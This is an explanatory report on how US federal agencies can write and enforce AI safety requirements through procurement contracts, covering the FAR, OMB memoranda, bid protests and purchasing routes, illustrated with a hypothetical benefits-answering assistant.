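# Enforcing AI safety requirements through government procurement

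## How a federal agency buys an AI system, and what makes a requirement enforceable

In government procurement, public agencies buy goods and services from private suppliers. US federal agencies do most of their buying under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook that each agency supplements with its own rules. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a growing part of what they buy. Agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO is the congressional agency that audits federal programs and decides most legal challenges to federal purchases.

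Some people see government contracts as a way to make AI companies test their systems, disclose what they find and keep safeguards in place, because a supplier that wants the government's money has to accept a contract. A safety term is a contract provision on an AI system's behavior, testing, disclosure or modification. Where no statute sets the rule, an agency can write a safety term into its next contract without waiting for Congress. The term may also have effects beyond that purchase. The Department of War, the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025, buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, and *AI policy's new power center* (Axios, 2026) argues that the department's conditions for winning contracts can become de facto rules well beyond military systems. A company that has built a testing routine for one very large customer has little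 reason not to use it for its other customers.

However, the company is not obliged to extend it. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Jessica Tillipman (2026) describes the current American approach as "regulation by contract" and judges it badly inadequate, partly because contracts, unlike statutes, bind only the parties who signed them. A hospital that uses the same model as a federal agency gains no rights from the agency's contract. The contract may not bind the model's developer either. If the agency buys from an integrator that has built a product on another company's model, the developer has promised the agency nothing unless the integrator has included the term in its own agreement with the developer (known as flowdown).

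### The benefits assistant

A hypothetical agency that pays public benefits wants an assistant to answer the public's questions about them. The assistant would be built on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The agency's officials want fewer than 1% of answers to contain harmful errors. They also want notice before the supplier changes the model, and the right to run their own tests.

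These wishes correspond to three kinds of safety term. The 1% figure is a performance threshold, a measurable level that the system must reach. The right to run tests falls under disclosure and access duties, which require the supplier to hand over information or open the system to inspection. The notice requirement is a limit on use or change, since the supplier may not alter the model until it has told the agency. Such limits can also restrict the buyer, as when a supplier's acceptable use policy prohibits certain uses of its product.

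The kinds of requirement differ in how easily a breach can be detected. If the supplier refuses to open the system for testing, the agency knows at once. A rising error rate is harder to detect. At 100,000 answers a month, the threshold allows almost 1,000 harmful ones, and no one can tell whether the true number is 900 or 3,000 without checking many answers against the benefits rules. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, a change of model may leave no visible trace.

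### From the need to the solicitation

A purchase normally starts in a program office, the part of the agency that will use the product. Its staff describe the need and try to find colleagues who can turn it into requirements. White House budget office guidance from 2025 directs agencies to assemble teams for this with expertise in purchasing, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights and law, but technical staff are scarce. Department of Veterans Affairs officials who were buying a system to help assess benefits claims told GAO that they struggled to set effective criteria for choosing a supplier because they lacked technical expertise.

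Some purchases have no such stage. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not requested. Purchases like this are quick, but they tend to lack contract terms covering AI, which in GAO's view raises the risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability.

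Officials next do market research to find out what suppliers sell and on what conditions. The law firm Sheppard Mullin notes that agencies must still do this before drafting new requirements documents, and before soliciting offers or placing orders above a set dollar threshold. The benefits agency can use this research to learn whether any supplier already measures harmful errors or warns customers of model updates. This matters because federal law gives preference to commercial products, meaning products of a kind sold to the public, which agencies buy under simpler rules and with fewer government terms. Tillipman writes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that such a purchase starts from the supplier's standard terms, and that the rules for these purchases make it hard for the government to obtain audit rights and transparency.

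In 2025 the council that maintains the FAR began posting replacement text for each part, and nearly every agency adopted it through class deviations, which are authorized departures from the regulations for whole groups of contracts. The first proposed rules did not come until June 2026. They would make market research part of acquisition planning and make many duties of contracting staff optional, as Government Executive reported in *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules* (2026). By late September the council had begun eight of the 12 rulemakings it needs, with no date for final rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Most agencies are therefore buying under text that has not completed formal rulemaking and that leaves more to individual judgment.

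Much of that judgment belongs to the contracting officer, the official with authority to sign, change and end a government contract. The program office may want a safety term, but only the contracting officer can commit the government to it. The contracting officer also decides how the agency will buy the system. The agency might run a new competition, or order from the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of contracts that GSA has negotiated in advance. Some agencies can use an "other transaction", an agreement that is exempt from most procurement law and used mainly for defense prototypes.

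An agency that rushes at this point can end up with a contract that lacks safety terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help draft plans for reducing disaster damage. Its officials told GAO that they could not meet their deadlines by awarding a new contract, so they used an existing one. That contract's terms did not allow them to require the vendor to run tests after award.

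The contracting officer next issues the solicitation, where the agency states what it wants to buy and how it will choose a vendor. Requirements left out at this stage are hard to add later. The Pentagon first funded Maven, a program that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability fast. Officials later told GAO that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables that the contracts had not clearly specified. They are now adding metrics and model performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.

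### Offers, evaluation and award

Companies that answer the solicitation are called offerors. In a negotiated purchase, agency evaluators compare the offers against the factors announced in the solicitation, and the contracting officer may then bargain with the strongest offerors. (The rewritten FAR calls these exchanges "negotiations" instead of "discussions", as the procurement publisher PubKGroup notes.) An offeror for the benefits assistant could use the negotiations to press for 3% instead of 1%, or for notice after a model change instead of before it.

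This is also the last point at which the agency can test a product before committing to it. The budget office encourages such testing and wants independent evaluations to use data that resemble real conditions and that the vendor cannot see, since a vendor that saw the test questions could tune its system to them. The Maven office went further and gave several vendors small contracts to try their products before making larger purchases. The contracting officer then awards the contract by signing it.

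### Protests

A competitor can challenge either the solicitation or the award through a bid protest. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Contract Bid Protests* lists three places to file one: the purchasing agency, GAO, and the Court of Federal Claims, whose decisions can be appealed to the Federal Circuit. All three use the same definition of who may protest, which GAO's regulations word as an actual or prospective bidder or offeror with a direct economic interest in the award. The full Federal Circuit confirmed the restriction to bidders and offerors in *Percipient.ai v. United States*, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. A benefits claimant who fears wrong answers from an AI system therefore cannot protest, nor can a safety organization that finds the solicitation too lax. Only companies that want the sale can protest, and a demanding safety term may make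 it harder for them to win.

GAO's *FAQs* set out the timetable for bid protests. A company that objects to the terms of a solicitation must generally protest before initial proposals are due. A company that objects to an award generally has 10 days to protest from when it knew, or should have known, the grounds. The agency answers within 30 days, the protester has 10 days to reply, and GAO must decide within 100 days of filing.

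Many protests end before GAO rules on them. In fiscal year 2025, GAO ruled on the merits of 380 protests and upheld 53, or 14% (GAO, 2025). Yet GAO told Congress in *Bid Protests* (2025) that protesters obtain some form of relief in about half of all cases, because agencies often take "corrective action" before any ruling. Agencies may re-evaluate the offers or amend the solicitation, and they don't have to explain why. An agency can therefore drop a contested safety term even though nobody has found anything wrong with it.

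When GAO upholds a protest, it can recommend a remedy but cannot order one. Agencies nearly always comply, and GAO reported no refusals in fiscal year 2026. The one refusal the year before involved an Air Force requirement that portable satellite terminals hold an Army certification before purchase. When one company asked whether the terminals needed the certification by the time proposals were due, the Air Force answered "Yes." ATP Gov offered a fully certified terminal for about $300 million. Its rival iGov offered one for about $180 million that still needed a modification, which would require a new certification. The Air Force chose iGov and let it seek the certification afterwards.

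GAO upheld ATP's protest in December 2024 and recommended that the Air Force either re-evaluate the offers under the stated rule or rewrite the rule and hold the competition again. ATP had filed too late to trigger an automatic halt to the work, so iGov had kept working on the contract during the protest. The Air Force did not dispute the ruling but declined to reopen the award, citing cost, delay and national security. ATP had told GAO that it would have offered a different and more capable terminal had it known that certification could wait, so the requirement had affected the competition even though it did not bind iGov.

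### Performance and closeout

Once the supplier starts work, GAO's role largely ends. Its rules, as FindLaw reproduces them, leave the management of an existing contract to the agency. Disputes between the supplier and the agency go to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims under the Contract Disputes Act, as GAO has explained in declining to hear such a case. If the benefits assistant starts to give harmful answers 3% of the time and the agency does nothing, a competitor that lost with a safer, more expensive system cannot ask GAO to make the agency enforce the threshold.

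AI differs most from ordinary purchases in its performance. A model that passes inspection may later become less accurate, or its supplier may replace it. GSA officials who run USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models, told GAO that they run the same set of tests on leading models over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices.

At closeout, the parties settle any remaining issues, including rights in data. Agencies can also record what went wrong, but they tend not to. GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined in depth was systematically collecting lessons from them. FEMA staff knew that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record of the problem, and FEMA renewed the arrangement for another 12 months. The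 agency has since retired the system.

### Four tests of an enforceable term

A safety term is enforceable, as we use the word here, if it has a valid legal basis, it survives a bid protest, the agency can detect a breach, and someone with the power to impose a consequence has a reason to impose it.

A contract term has a legal basis if a statute, regulation or authorized deviation lets the contracting officer demand it and no other rule forbids it. Budget office memoranda direct agencies to ask for various protections, but a supplier owes only what its contract contains. The FAR's default clauses and the Contract Disputes Act do not apply to an other transaction, so the parties have to write their own remedies into the agreement.

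Even if the term is lawful, to survive a protest the agency has to be able to defend the 1% figure against a company that cannot meet it, and then apply it evenly to every offer. The Air Force failed to treat offers evenly.

Detection is as much a technical problem as a legal one. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist. The benefits agency would have to build its own tests, and without a right of access it would depend on the supplier's figures.

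The last test is the easiest to overlook, because a contract with a clear remedy looks complete. The Air Force could end iGov's order, but it also had a cheaper terminal on the way, and the cost of termination grew with every month of work. The benefits agency would face similar pressure after a year, with thousands of people using the assistant and no replacement ready. Its contracting officer could cancel over an error rate of 1.5%, but the program office would probably ask for patience.

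The three terms in the example have different weaknesses. The threshold is the most vulnerable to protest and the most expensive to check. The right to run tests depends heavily on the purchasing route, as FEMA discovered, but a supplier's refusal to allow them is obvious. The notice requirement puts little burden on a supplier and should attract few challenges, but the supplier may be the only party that knows when the requirement has been broken.

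## Finding legal authority for a safety term

A contracting officer can put the benefits agency's three terms into a contract without a statute on AI, because contracting officers have long had wide freedom to specify what their agency needs, as long as no law or regulation forbids the term. It is harder to find a rule that requires an agency to ask for a safety term when its officials would rather not, and that will still be in force when the next contract comes up.

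Such a rule can come from Congress, the FAR Council, the president, or the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The table ranks the possible sources roughly by legal strength.

| Source | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Agencies, and suppliers if the text covers them | Congress repeals it |
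| FAR clause | The FAR Council, after public comment | Contracting officers, and suppliers whose contracts contain it | The council makes a new rule, again after comment |
| Class deviation | An agency, usually with the council's approval | The agency's contracting officers, and suppliers whose contracts contain the new text | The agency issues another deviation |
| Executive order | The president | Executive agencies | A president revokes it |
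| OMB memorandum | The director of OMB | Executive agencies | A director rescinds it |
| Term written for one contract | The contracting officer and the supplier | Those two parties | The contract expires, or the parties amend it |

A class deviation ranks above an executive order because it supplies contract text, although an agency can replace it just as quickly. A term written for one contract ranks last because no other purchase has to include it, but it binds the supplier that signed the contract as much as a FAR clause would.

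Congress has left most of the detail on AI purchases to OMB. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 directs OMB to ensure that AI contracts follow OMB's guidance on using AI, and lists some aims. An administration therefore needs some memorandum on AI purchases but can rewrite nearly all of it. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, calls these memoranda "intermediate instruments" because they turn general principles into structures and procedures that agencies can act on.

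### What the current memoranda require

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers AI contracts solicited on or after September 30, 2025, and older contracts when an agency renews or extends them. It supports the three terms for the benefits assistant to very different degrees.

OMB requires contracts to let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, such as every quarter, and the supplier must provide the access and time for independent evaluation. An agency can leave the testing to the supplier, but it must then watch the work closely and, if practicable, obtain results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce.

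The 1% threshold has weaker support. OMB encourages agencies to make suppliers meet performance standards before deploying a new version and return to the old version if the new one falls short, but OMB sets no standards itself. Notice of changes has the least support, since agencies need only "consider" requiring notice before a supplier adds new AI enhancements, features or components. A supplier could argue that a routine update to the existing model is none of these. So the benefits agency could follow M-25-22 and still sign a contract without two of its three terms.

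The memorandum does not cover the intelligence agencies or AI that forms part of a national security system. The Department of War has its own directive, which calls for contracts that permit "any lawful use" of a model. The memorandum also excludes AI that a contractor chooses to use for its own convenience, and common commercial products with some AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. The maintenance software that GSA received with an unrequested chatbot might qualify as such a product if it is widely available to the public, because tracking building maintenance is a substantial purpose that does not depend on AI.

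OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) sets stricter rules for high-impact AI, which it defines as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development work must review. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and, when appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. M-25-22 requires contracts to ensure compliance with these practices, so a supplier may have to disclose information for the impact assessment that it would otherwise withhold.

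The benefits assistant may or may not count as high-impact, depending on what it does. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for deciding who gets federal benefits or who can apply for them. An assistant that screens applications would qualify, but one that only answers questions might not, because the agency could argue that it makes no decisions based on the answers. Yet a person whom the assistant wrongly calls ineligible may never apply, leaving the agency with no decision to review. The contracting officer should settle the classification before writing the solicitation, since OMB wants solicitations to disclose high-impact uses when practicable.

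An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of the practices for a particular high-impact system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. Pilot programs of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. No one outside the agency has to approve either decision in advance. If a system without a waiver fails to comply, the agency must stop using it, but this does not by itself entitle the agency to a refund from the supplier.

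### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

Under the Biden administration, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18, required agencies to include, as far as practicable, a contract term under which suppliers would disclose serious AI incidents within 72 hours, or in a timely manner depending on severity. Contracts for generative AI intended for general use across an agency had to require suppliers to document red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and what the suppliers had done about the problems found. M-25-22 contains neither requirement.

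The old memorandum, M-24-18, also gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to bring existing contracts into compliance if the AI affected people's rights or safety. M-25-22 does not apply to an existing contract until the agency renews or extends it. M-24-18 prohibited contract terms that stopped an agency from disclosing its test results. M-25-22 prohibits only terms that stop the agency from disclosing them "internally", so a supplier could ask for a ban on publication.

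The new memorandum, M-25-22, requires regular monitoring rights in AI contracts generally, while M-24-18 required them only for AI that affected rights or safety. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasizes what survived, and much of the testing language did. The new memorandum mainly cut what suppliers must report without being asked, and agencies with few technical staff depend on such reports more than most.

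President Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind M-24-18 in January 2025. As Brookings notes, the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order, so the memorandum stayed in place. Its general rules began to apply to solicitations on March 23, 2025, but OMB replaced it on April 3, only 11 days later.

### Regulating a model's behavior by memorandum

OMB went further in December 2025 with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), which carries out President Trump's July executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order sets two principles for large language models that agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality"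 principle bars a model from manipulating its answers in favor of ideological dogmas, and bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in its outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Every solicitation or order for a language model issued since December 11, 2025 must include requirements for complying with these principles, regardless of how the agency plans to use the model. National security systems and models obtained under a free open-source license are exempt. Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, summary documents on the model, system or data, user guides, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They can also ask about system prompts (standing instructions to the model), safety filters and the results of bias tests, but should avoid forcing vendors to disclose model weights, the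 numbers that determine how a model responds.

OMB wants agencies to enforce the relevant requirements by identifying them as "material to eligibility and payment", so that an agency can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. M-25-22 has no such provision for its testing terms. An administration could copy this language to enforce safety terms.

M-26-04 has no method of measuring compliance that a safety term could copy. OMB leaves agencies to judge neutrality largely from vendors' documents and self-evaluations. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticizes this reliance on self-evaluation and the weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies should modify those contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they exercise an option to extend them. OMB acknowledges that an agency buying through a reseller may get only as much information as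 the original developer is willing to share.

The benefits agency could still use the truth-seeking principle in M-26-04 as a mandatory basis for some accuracy requirement, which M-25-22 only encourages. The principle applies because an assistant that confidently misstates an eligibility rule is not answering a factual question truthfully. The agency would have to add the 1% figure and the test itself. It should also note that M-26-04 lapses in December 2027, two years after its issue, unless OMB extends it.

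### Why a memorandum does not bind the supplier

OMB addresses its memoranda to the heads of agencies, who answer to the president, unlike suppliers. M-24-18 stated that it "does not create rights or obligations for contractors or the public", and M-25-21 has a similar footnote about the public. If the benefits agency forgets to include a right to run tests in its contract, it has disobeyed OMB, and OMB can raise the matter with the agency. But the supplier never agreed to the tests and can refuse to open its system.

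A competitor cannot easily get the omission corrected. GAO decides whether agencies have violated procurement statutes and regulations, and it has long held that outsiders cannot enforce internal guidance in a protest. The Court of Federal Claims also hears alleged violations of a statute or regulation, though it can set aside an irrational decision as well. A company with a safer assistant would therefore need to show more than that the agency ignored M-25-22 in its solicitation. The company's position improves once the agency writes the term into the solicitation, because the agency must then apply it evenly, as the Air Force's satellite terminal procurement showed.

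Competitors can also challenge a term that the White House wants, and an executive order is a poor defense if the term conflicts with a statute. The Internal Revenue Service gave Iron Mountain a contract to scan tax filings without holding a competition, and cited an executive order on digital payments as justification. The Court of Federal Claims rejected that justification in August 2025, according to Pillsbury's *Executive Orders Don’t Trump the FAR*. In January 2025, in *MVL USA v. United States*, the same court ruled for construction companies that objected to a requirement for labor agreements on large building projects. The requirement came from an executive order and had its own FAR clause, but the court held that agencies had applied it in violation of the Competition in Contracting Act, which requires full and open competition. A protester has since cited the decision before GAO.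 A safety term based on an executive order could fail in the same way, even with its own FAR clause, if it excluded capable suppliers without a good reason.

Under the Christian doctrine, a court will in rare cases supply a term that the contracting officer left out. The doctrine takes its name from *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States*, a 1963 case about a housing project at Fort Polk that the government had canceled. The contract lacked the standard clause that lets the government end a contract for its own convenience. The Court of Claims read the clause into the contract because regulations required it, and so denied the contractor its expected profits. Later decisions limit the doctrine to mandatory clauses that express a significant or deeply ingrained strand of procurement policy.

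A court is unlikely to use the doctrine to add an AI testing right that an agency forgot to include in a contract. M-25-22 is not a regulation, and it lists subjects for contract terms without supplying a clause, so the court would have no text to insert. (GSA has drafted a clause for its own contracts.) If the FAR Council adopted a mandatory clause on AI testing, the argument would become plausible, but the government would still have to persuade a judge that such a new requirement was significant enough for the doctrine to apply.

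### The duty to ask for comments

A FAR clause is durable largely because it is slow to make. Section 1707 of title 41 of the U.S. Code, *Publication of proposed regulations* (2019), covers any procurement policy, regulation, procedure or form that relates to the spending of appropriated funds. If the measure has a significant effect outside the issuing agency, or a significant cost or administrative impact on contractors or offerors, it cannot take effect until 60 days after the agency publishes it for comment. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 41, §1707*, an agency head can skip the wait for urgent and compelling reasons, but must label the measure temporary and take comments for 30 days.

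Anyone can comment, including benefits claimants and safety organizations that have no right to protest. For them, commenting may be the only formal chance to influence a safety term before it takes effect.

A term written for a single purchase is unlikely to trigger the duty, but the same wording imposed on every AI supplier an agency uses looks much more like a procurement policy. M-26-04 is open to this objection too, because it directs agencies to put new requirements on suppliers into every purchase of a language model, and OMB applied it to solicitations issued after its date, without a 60-day wait.

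The biggest test concerns the class deviations that agencies used to adopt the rewritten FAR. The FAR itself authorizes deviations, and Mansfield, in *Deviations From The FAR*, quotes its advice that new techniques should not be stifled just because they require one. But Mansfield also treats some deviations as requiring public notice and comment. The FAR Council (2025) told agencies that it would go through the section 1707 notice-and-comment process later. In July 2026 Don Acquisition, a company that trains people in federal purchasing, asked the Court of Federal Claims to rule that this sequence is unlawful. Schwabe's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Faces Legal Challenge* reports that the company objects to GSA's use of the new text in its Multiple Award Schedule, where GSA applied dozens of changes to existing contracts through mass modifications. If the company wins, GSA may have to undo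 terms that suppliers have already accepted.

An agency that wants a safety term across all its AI contracts therefore has to choose between a term it can adopt quickly and one that is likely to last. Deviations are quick to get. During the overhaul, the FAR Council promised to decide on agencies' requests for approval within five business days, and let them proceed if it failed to answer in time. According to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the rewritten rules generally require the council's approval for class deviations, except where an agency is carrying out executive or statutory direction specific to it. Deviations can also be canceled quickly. The Commerce Department memorandum *PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025) canceled 14 earlier deviations and replaced them with a single new one.

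### How far a president can go

Presidents who want to put conditions on contractors without a new statute usually rely on the Procurement Act of 1949. The act lets the president set policies he considers necessary for an "economical and efficient" system of federal purchasing. Courts have often required only a reasonably close connection between the policy and economy or efficiency.

President Biden tested the limits in September 2021 with an order that led to a COVID-19 vaccine mandate for contractors' employees. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, which would make contracts cheaper and more reliable. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits all upheld injunctions against the mandate. The judges worried that the argument had no clear limit, since almost anything that makes workers healthier also makes them more productive. The Ninth Circuit sided with the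 government in 2023, but vacated that decision after Biden revoked the mandate. The Supreme Court never settled the question, so another president can try again in a circuit that has not ruled.

A limit on harmful answers from the benefits assistant has a much closer connection to purchasing than a vaccine mandate does. It describes the service the agency is paying for, and the agency has to pay to correct wrong answers. An order requiring AI companies to keep certain safeguards in all their models, including those they never sell to the government, would be more like the vaccine mandate. The rule in M-26-04 about what developers may encode falls between the two, because it concerns the purchased product but also affects how the company trains it.

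A more recent order shows how quickly a president's policy can reach contracts while its legality is still in dispute. On March 26, 2026, President Trump signed an order against "racially discriminatory" diversity activities by contractors. The FAR Council issued model contract text on April 20, and the Department of Transportation adopted it through a class deviation, effective immediately. Law360's *States Seek Win Over Trump Admin In DEI Contracts Dispute* reports that nineteen states and Washington, D.C. have asked a federal judge in Maryland to vacate the agencies' implementation of the order.

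### A memorandum withdrawn and a statute in force

A safety requirement that rests on a memorandum alone can be rescinded without a vote in Congress or a rulemaking, as happened with software security. In 2022 OMB told agencies to obtain a signed statement from software producers that they followed secure development practices, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency designed a common form for it. On January 23, 2026, OMB's two-page *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) rescinded the policy, calling the old process "unproven and burdensome".

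Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) explains that agencies may still choose to use the attestation form and related materials. They can also write contracts that require a producer to list its software's components on request. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) predicts that each agency will develop its own requirements. OMB reasonably argued that one form could not suit every risk, but an agency that wants the attestation must now justify it to suppliers without being able to say that every other agency asks for the same thing.

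Congress wrote AI security requirements for defense purchases into statute, so a new defense secretary or budget director cannot rescind them. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Department of War to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as tampering and theft, and to apply it to suppliers through its contracting rules. The act also orders the department to keep AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek off its systems. Officials must still write the framework's standards and put them into contracts, so a reluctant department could weaken the framework through delay or undemanding standards.

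The defense provisions do not apply to the benefits agency, so its terms rest on M-25-22, M-26-04 and its contracting officer's authority. Its best protection against a change of policy is a signed contract. If OMB rescinded both memoranda a month after the award, the supplier would still have to open its system for testing unless the agency waived the requirement.

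## Choosing the purchasing route

The benefits agency has the authority to ask for its three terms, but its choice of purchasing route affects whether any supplier will accept them. Tillipman's article in Washington Technology finds that the rights and bargaining power of the agency and the supplier vary among the main routes. The routes overlap. For example, a reseller may hold a Schedule contract, and an agency can run a negotiated competition for a commercial product.

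| Route | Government clauses that attach automatically | Room to negotiate | Direct dealing with the model's developer? | Who can protest, and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated FAR contract | The full set of FAR and agency clauses for that type of purchase | Widest of the FAR routes | Only if the developer makes the offer itself | Actual or prospective offerors, at the agency, GAO or the Court of Federal Claims |
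| Commercial-product contract | A shorter set for commercial purchases | Limited, since the supplier's standard terms are the starting point | Only if the developer sells its own product | Same as for a negotiated contract |
| Multiple Award Schedule order, including OneGov | Those in GSA's master contract | Little, since the agency inherits GSA's terms | Only if the developer holds the Schedule contract | Companies that could compete for the order, in the same three places, with no minimum value |
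| Reseller or cloud platform | Those in the contract the agency orders from | The seller can promise only what it controls | No, unless the platform's owner also made the model | Depends on the contract the agency orders from |
| Other transaction | None from the FAR | Nearly everything is open | Often | GAO reviews only whether the agency could lawfully use this route; judges disagree about the court's role |

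A Schedule order is quick because GSA has already settled the terms, which leaves the agency little control over them. A negotiated contract takes longer but gives the agency far more control and keeps the award open to full outside review. An other transaction can be quick and tailored to the agency's needs, but competitors have few ways to contest it.

### Negotiated and commercial contracts

Part 15 of the FAR, which governs negotiated purchases, gives agencies the most freedom to ask for tailored terms on use, data, transparency and governance. Tillipman writes that agencies often avoid it for AI because of its long timelines and heavy procedure. A Part 15 contract could include all three of the benefits agency's terms if at least one capable company would sign it.

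In a commercial purchase, the agency can ask for more than other customers get, but the supplier may refuse or charge extra. According to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, this makes the commercial rules a poor tool for compelling a supplier to disclose training data, model weights or audit logs. The benefits agency can count harmful answers without seeing weights or training data. Audit logs would be more useful to it, because they might show when the model changed.

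Agencies also acquire AI, such as Microsoft Copilot, as an upgrade to software they already license. The existing license then governs the AI. An agency that wants the right to test the new feature has to reopen the whole agreement, so the supplier's standard terms usually apply.

### Schedule orders and OneGov

An agency that orders from the Multiple Award Schedule has limited authority to change what GSA negotiated. If GSA's master contract with a seller includes an acceptable use policy, the ordering agency generally cannot override it. This limit could help enforce safety terms, because a testing right in the master contracts would apply to every order, including those from agencies with no technical staff.

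OneGov is GSA's program for negotiating discounts for the whole government, preferably directly with software makers. Konkel (2026) reports in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that the Maryland firm (US)AI, which is separate from GSA's own USAi platform, will offer agencies discounts on licenses and pilots through September 30, 2028. A direct contract gives the government a promise from the company that makes the product. Some OneGov discounts reach agencies through resellers instead, so an agency should check which company will sign.

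Very low prices create a different problem. Tech Policy Press' *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks to Public Procurement* criticizes a deal that offered AI to the government for $1, arguing that it strengthens the industry's hold on government and leaves communities with few protections. Such a price also weakens enforcement, because agencies normally put pressure on suppliers by withholding payment, and withholding $1 has almost no effect.

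### Buying from a seller that does not control the model

Suppose the benefits agency buys its assistant from a small company that built it on another firm's language model. The contract requires 30 days' notice before any change to the model. The small company signs because it wants the sale.

The small company probably did not negotiate its agreement with the developer. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs through its Schedule contract. The company reaches the underlying model through an API, a connection that lets one firm's software send requests to another's. It accepts the API's standard terms by clicking a button and cannot negotiate them. Baker Botts analyzed a draft GSA clause from March 2026, which GSA has since changed, but the problem exists under any clause that makes a seller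 responsible for a developer's conduct.

If the developer then updates the model without warning, it has broken no promise to the agency. If its standard terms allow updates at any time, it may not have broken its agreement with the small company either. The small company has breached its contract with the agency, perhaps unknowingly, because it may learn of the update only when the assistant's answers change.

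The agency can withhold payment from the small company or end the contract, but neither remedy brings back the old model. The small company cannot restore it, and the agency cannot require the developer to do so because it has no contract with the developer. Large penalties would not help much, because they would fall on a firm that could not have prevented the breach. They might also deter careful resellers from bidding, leaving the agency with those that sign without checking.

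An agency can reduce the problem before awarding a contract by asking each seller to show its agreement with the developer. A seller that has negotiated a right to advance notice can pass it on. A large cloud platform may also be better placed than a small reseller, because it often hosts the model on its own servers and may be able to keep a particular version running. But the developer still decides how to train the model, and usually how long to support it.

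### Dollar limits on task-order protests

Agencies often sign a broad contract with several companies and then place task orders under it as needs arise. According to PilieroMazza's *Loser Pays*, competitors can protest one of these orders at GAO only if it is worth more than $10 million for a civilian agency or $35 million for a defense agency. These minimums do not apply if the order exceeds the scope, period or maximum value of the underlying contract. Competitors can protest orders of any value from GSA's Schedule, either at GAO or at the Court of Federal Claims.

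GAO applies the limits strictly. In *Tribal Health, LLC* (2025), it declined to consider whether a civilian agency had improperly issued an order worth less than $10 million. In another case, Integral Federal offered to fill a defense order for more than $35 million, then protested that the agency had changed its staffing requirements without amending the solicitation. According to PubKGroup's *What's the Price of Jurisdiction?*, GAO dismissed the protest because the order the agency awarded was worth less than $35 million.

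An agency could drop a safety term and escape review in the same way. Suppose one company offers to fill a defense order for $38 million, including $6 million for testing. The agency excuses a rival from the testing and gives it the order for $32 million. The first company's complaint is much like ATP's about the satellite terminals, but GAO would probably dismiss it because of the order's price.

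The Court of Federal Claims is rarely an alternative, because statutes restrict its review of task orders. In *United Aero Group v. United States*, a company objected when the State Department directed a rival to maintain helicopters under an existing order. According to Pillsbury, the court found in September 2025 that it had no jurisdiction. An agency may therefore face no protest if it adds an AI tool to an existing order and the tool falls within that order's scope.

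In July 2026 GSA asked Congress to raise the civilian limit to $35 million and extend it to Schedule orders. A competitor that objected to a $5 million Schedule order for a benefits assistant would then be unable to protest at GAO. GSA also wants civilian agencies to be able to withhold up to 5% of certain payments from an incumbent contractor that protests, a power Congress gave the Department of War in December 2025. Under that power, the contractor forfeits the money if GAO finds that the protest stated no valid grounds.

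### Other transactions and GAO

Congress created other transactions in 1958 to help NASA win the space race, and extended them to defense research in 1989 and defense prototypes in 1994. The Defense Department signed 496 worth $2.2 billion in fiscal year 2017, and 4,391 worth $10.7 billion in 2022, according to figures in *Raytheon Company v. United States* (Bonilla, 2025). GAO counted nearly a dozen agencies with the authority to use them in 2016. Most civilian agencies lack it, so the benefits agency might not be able to use this route.

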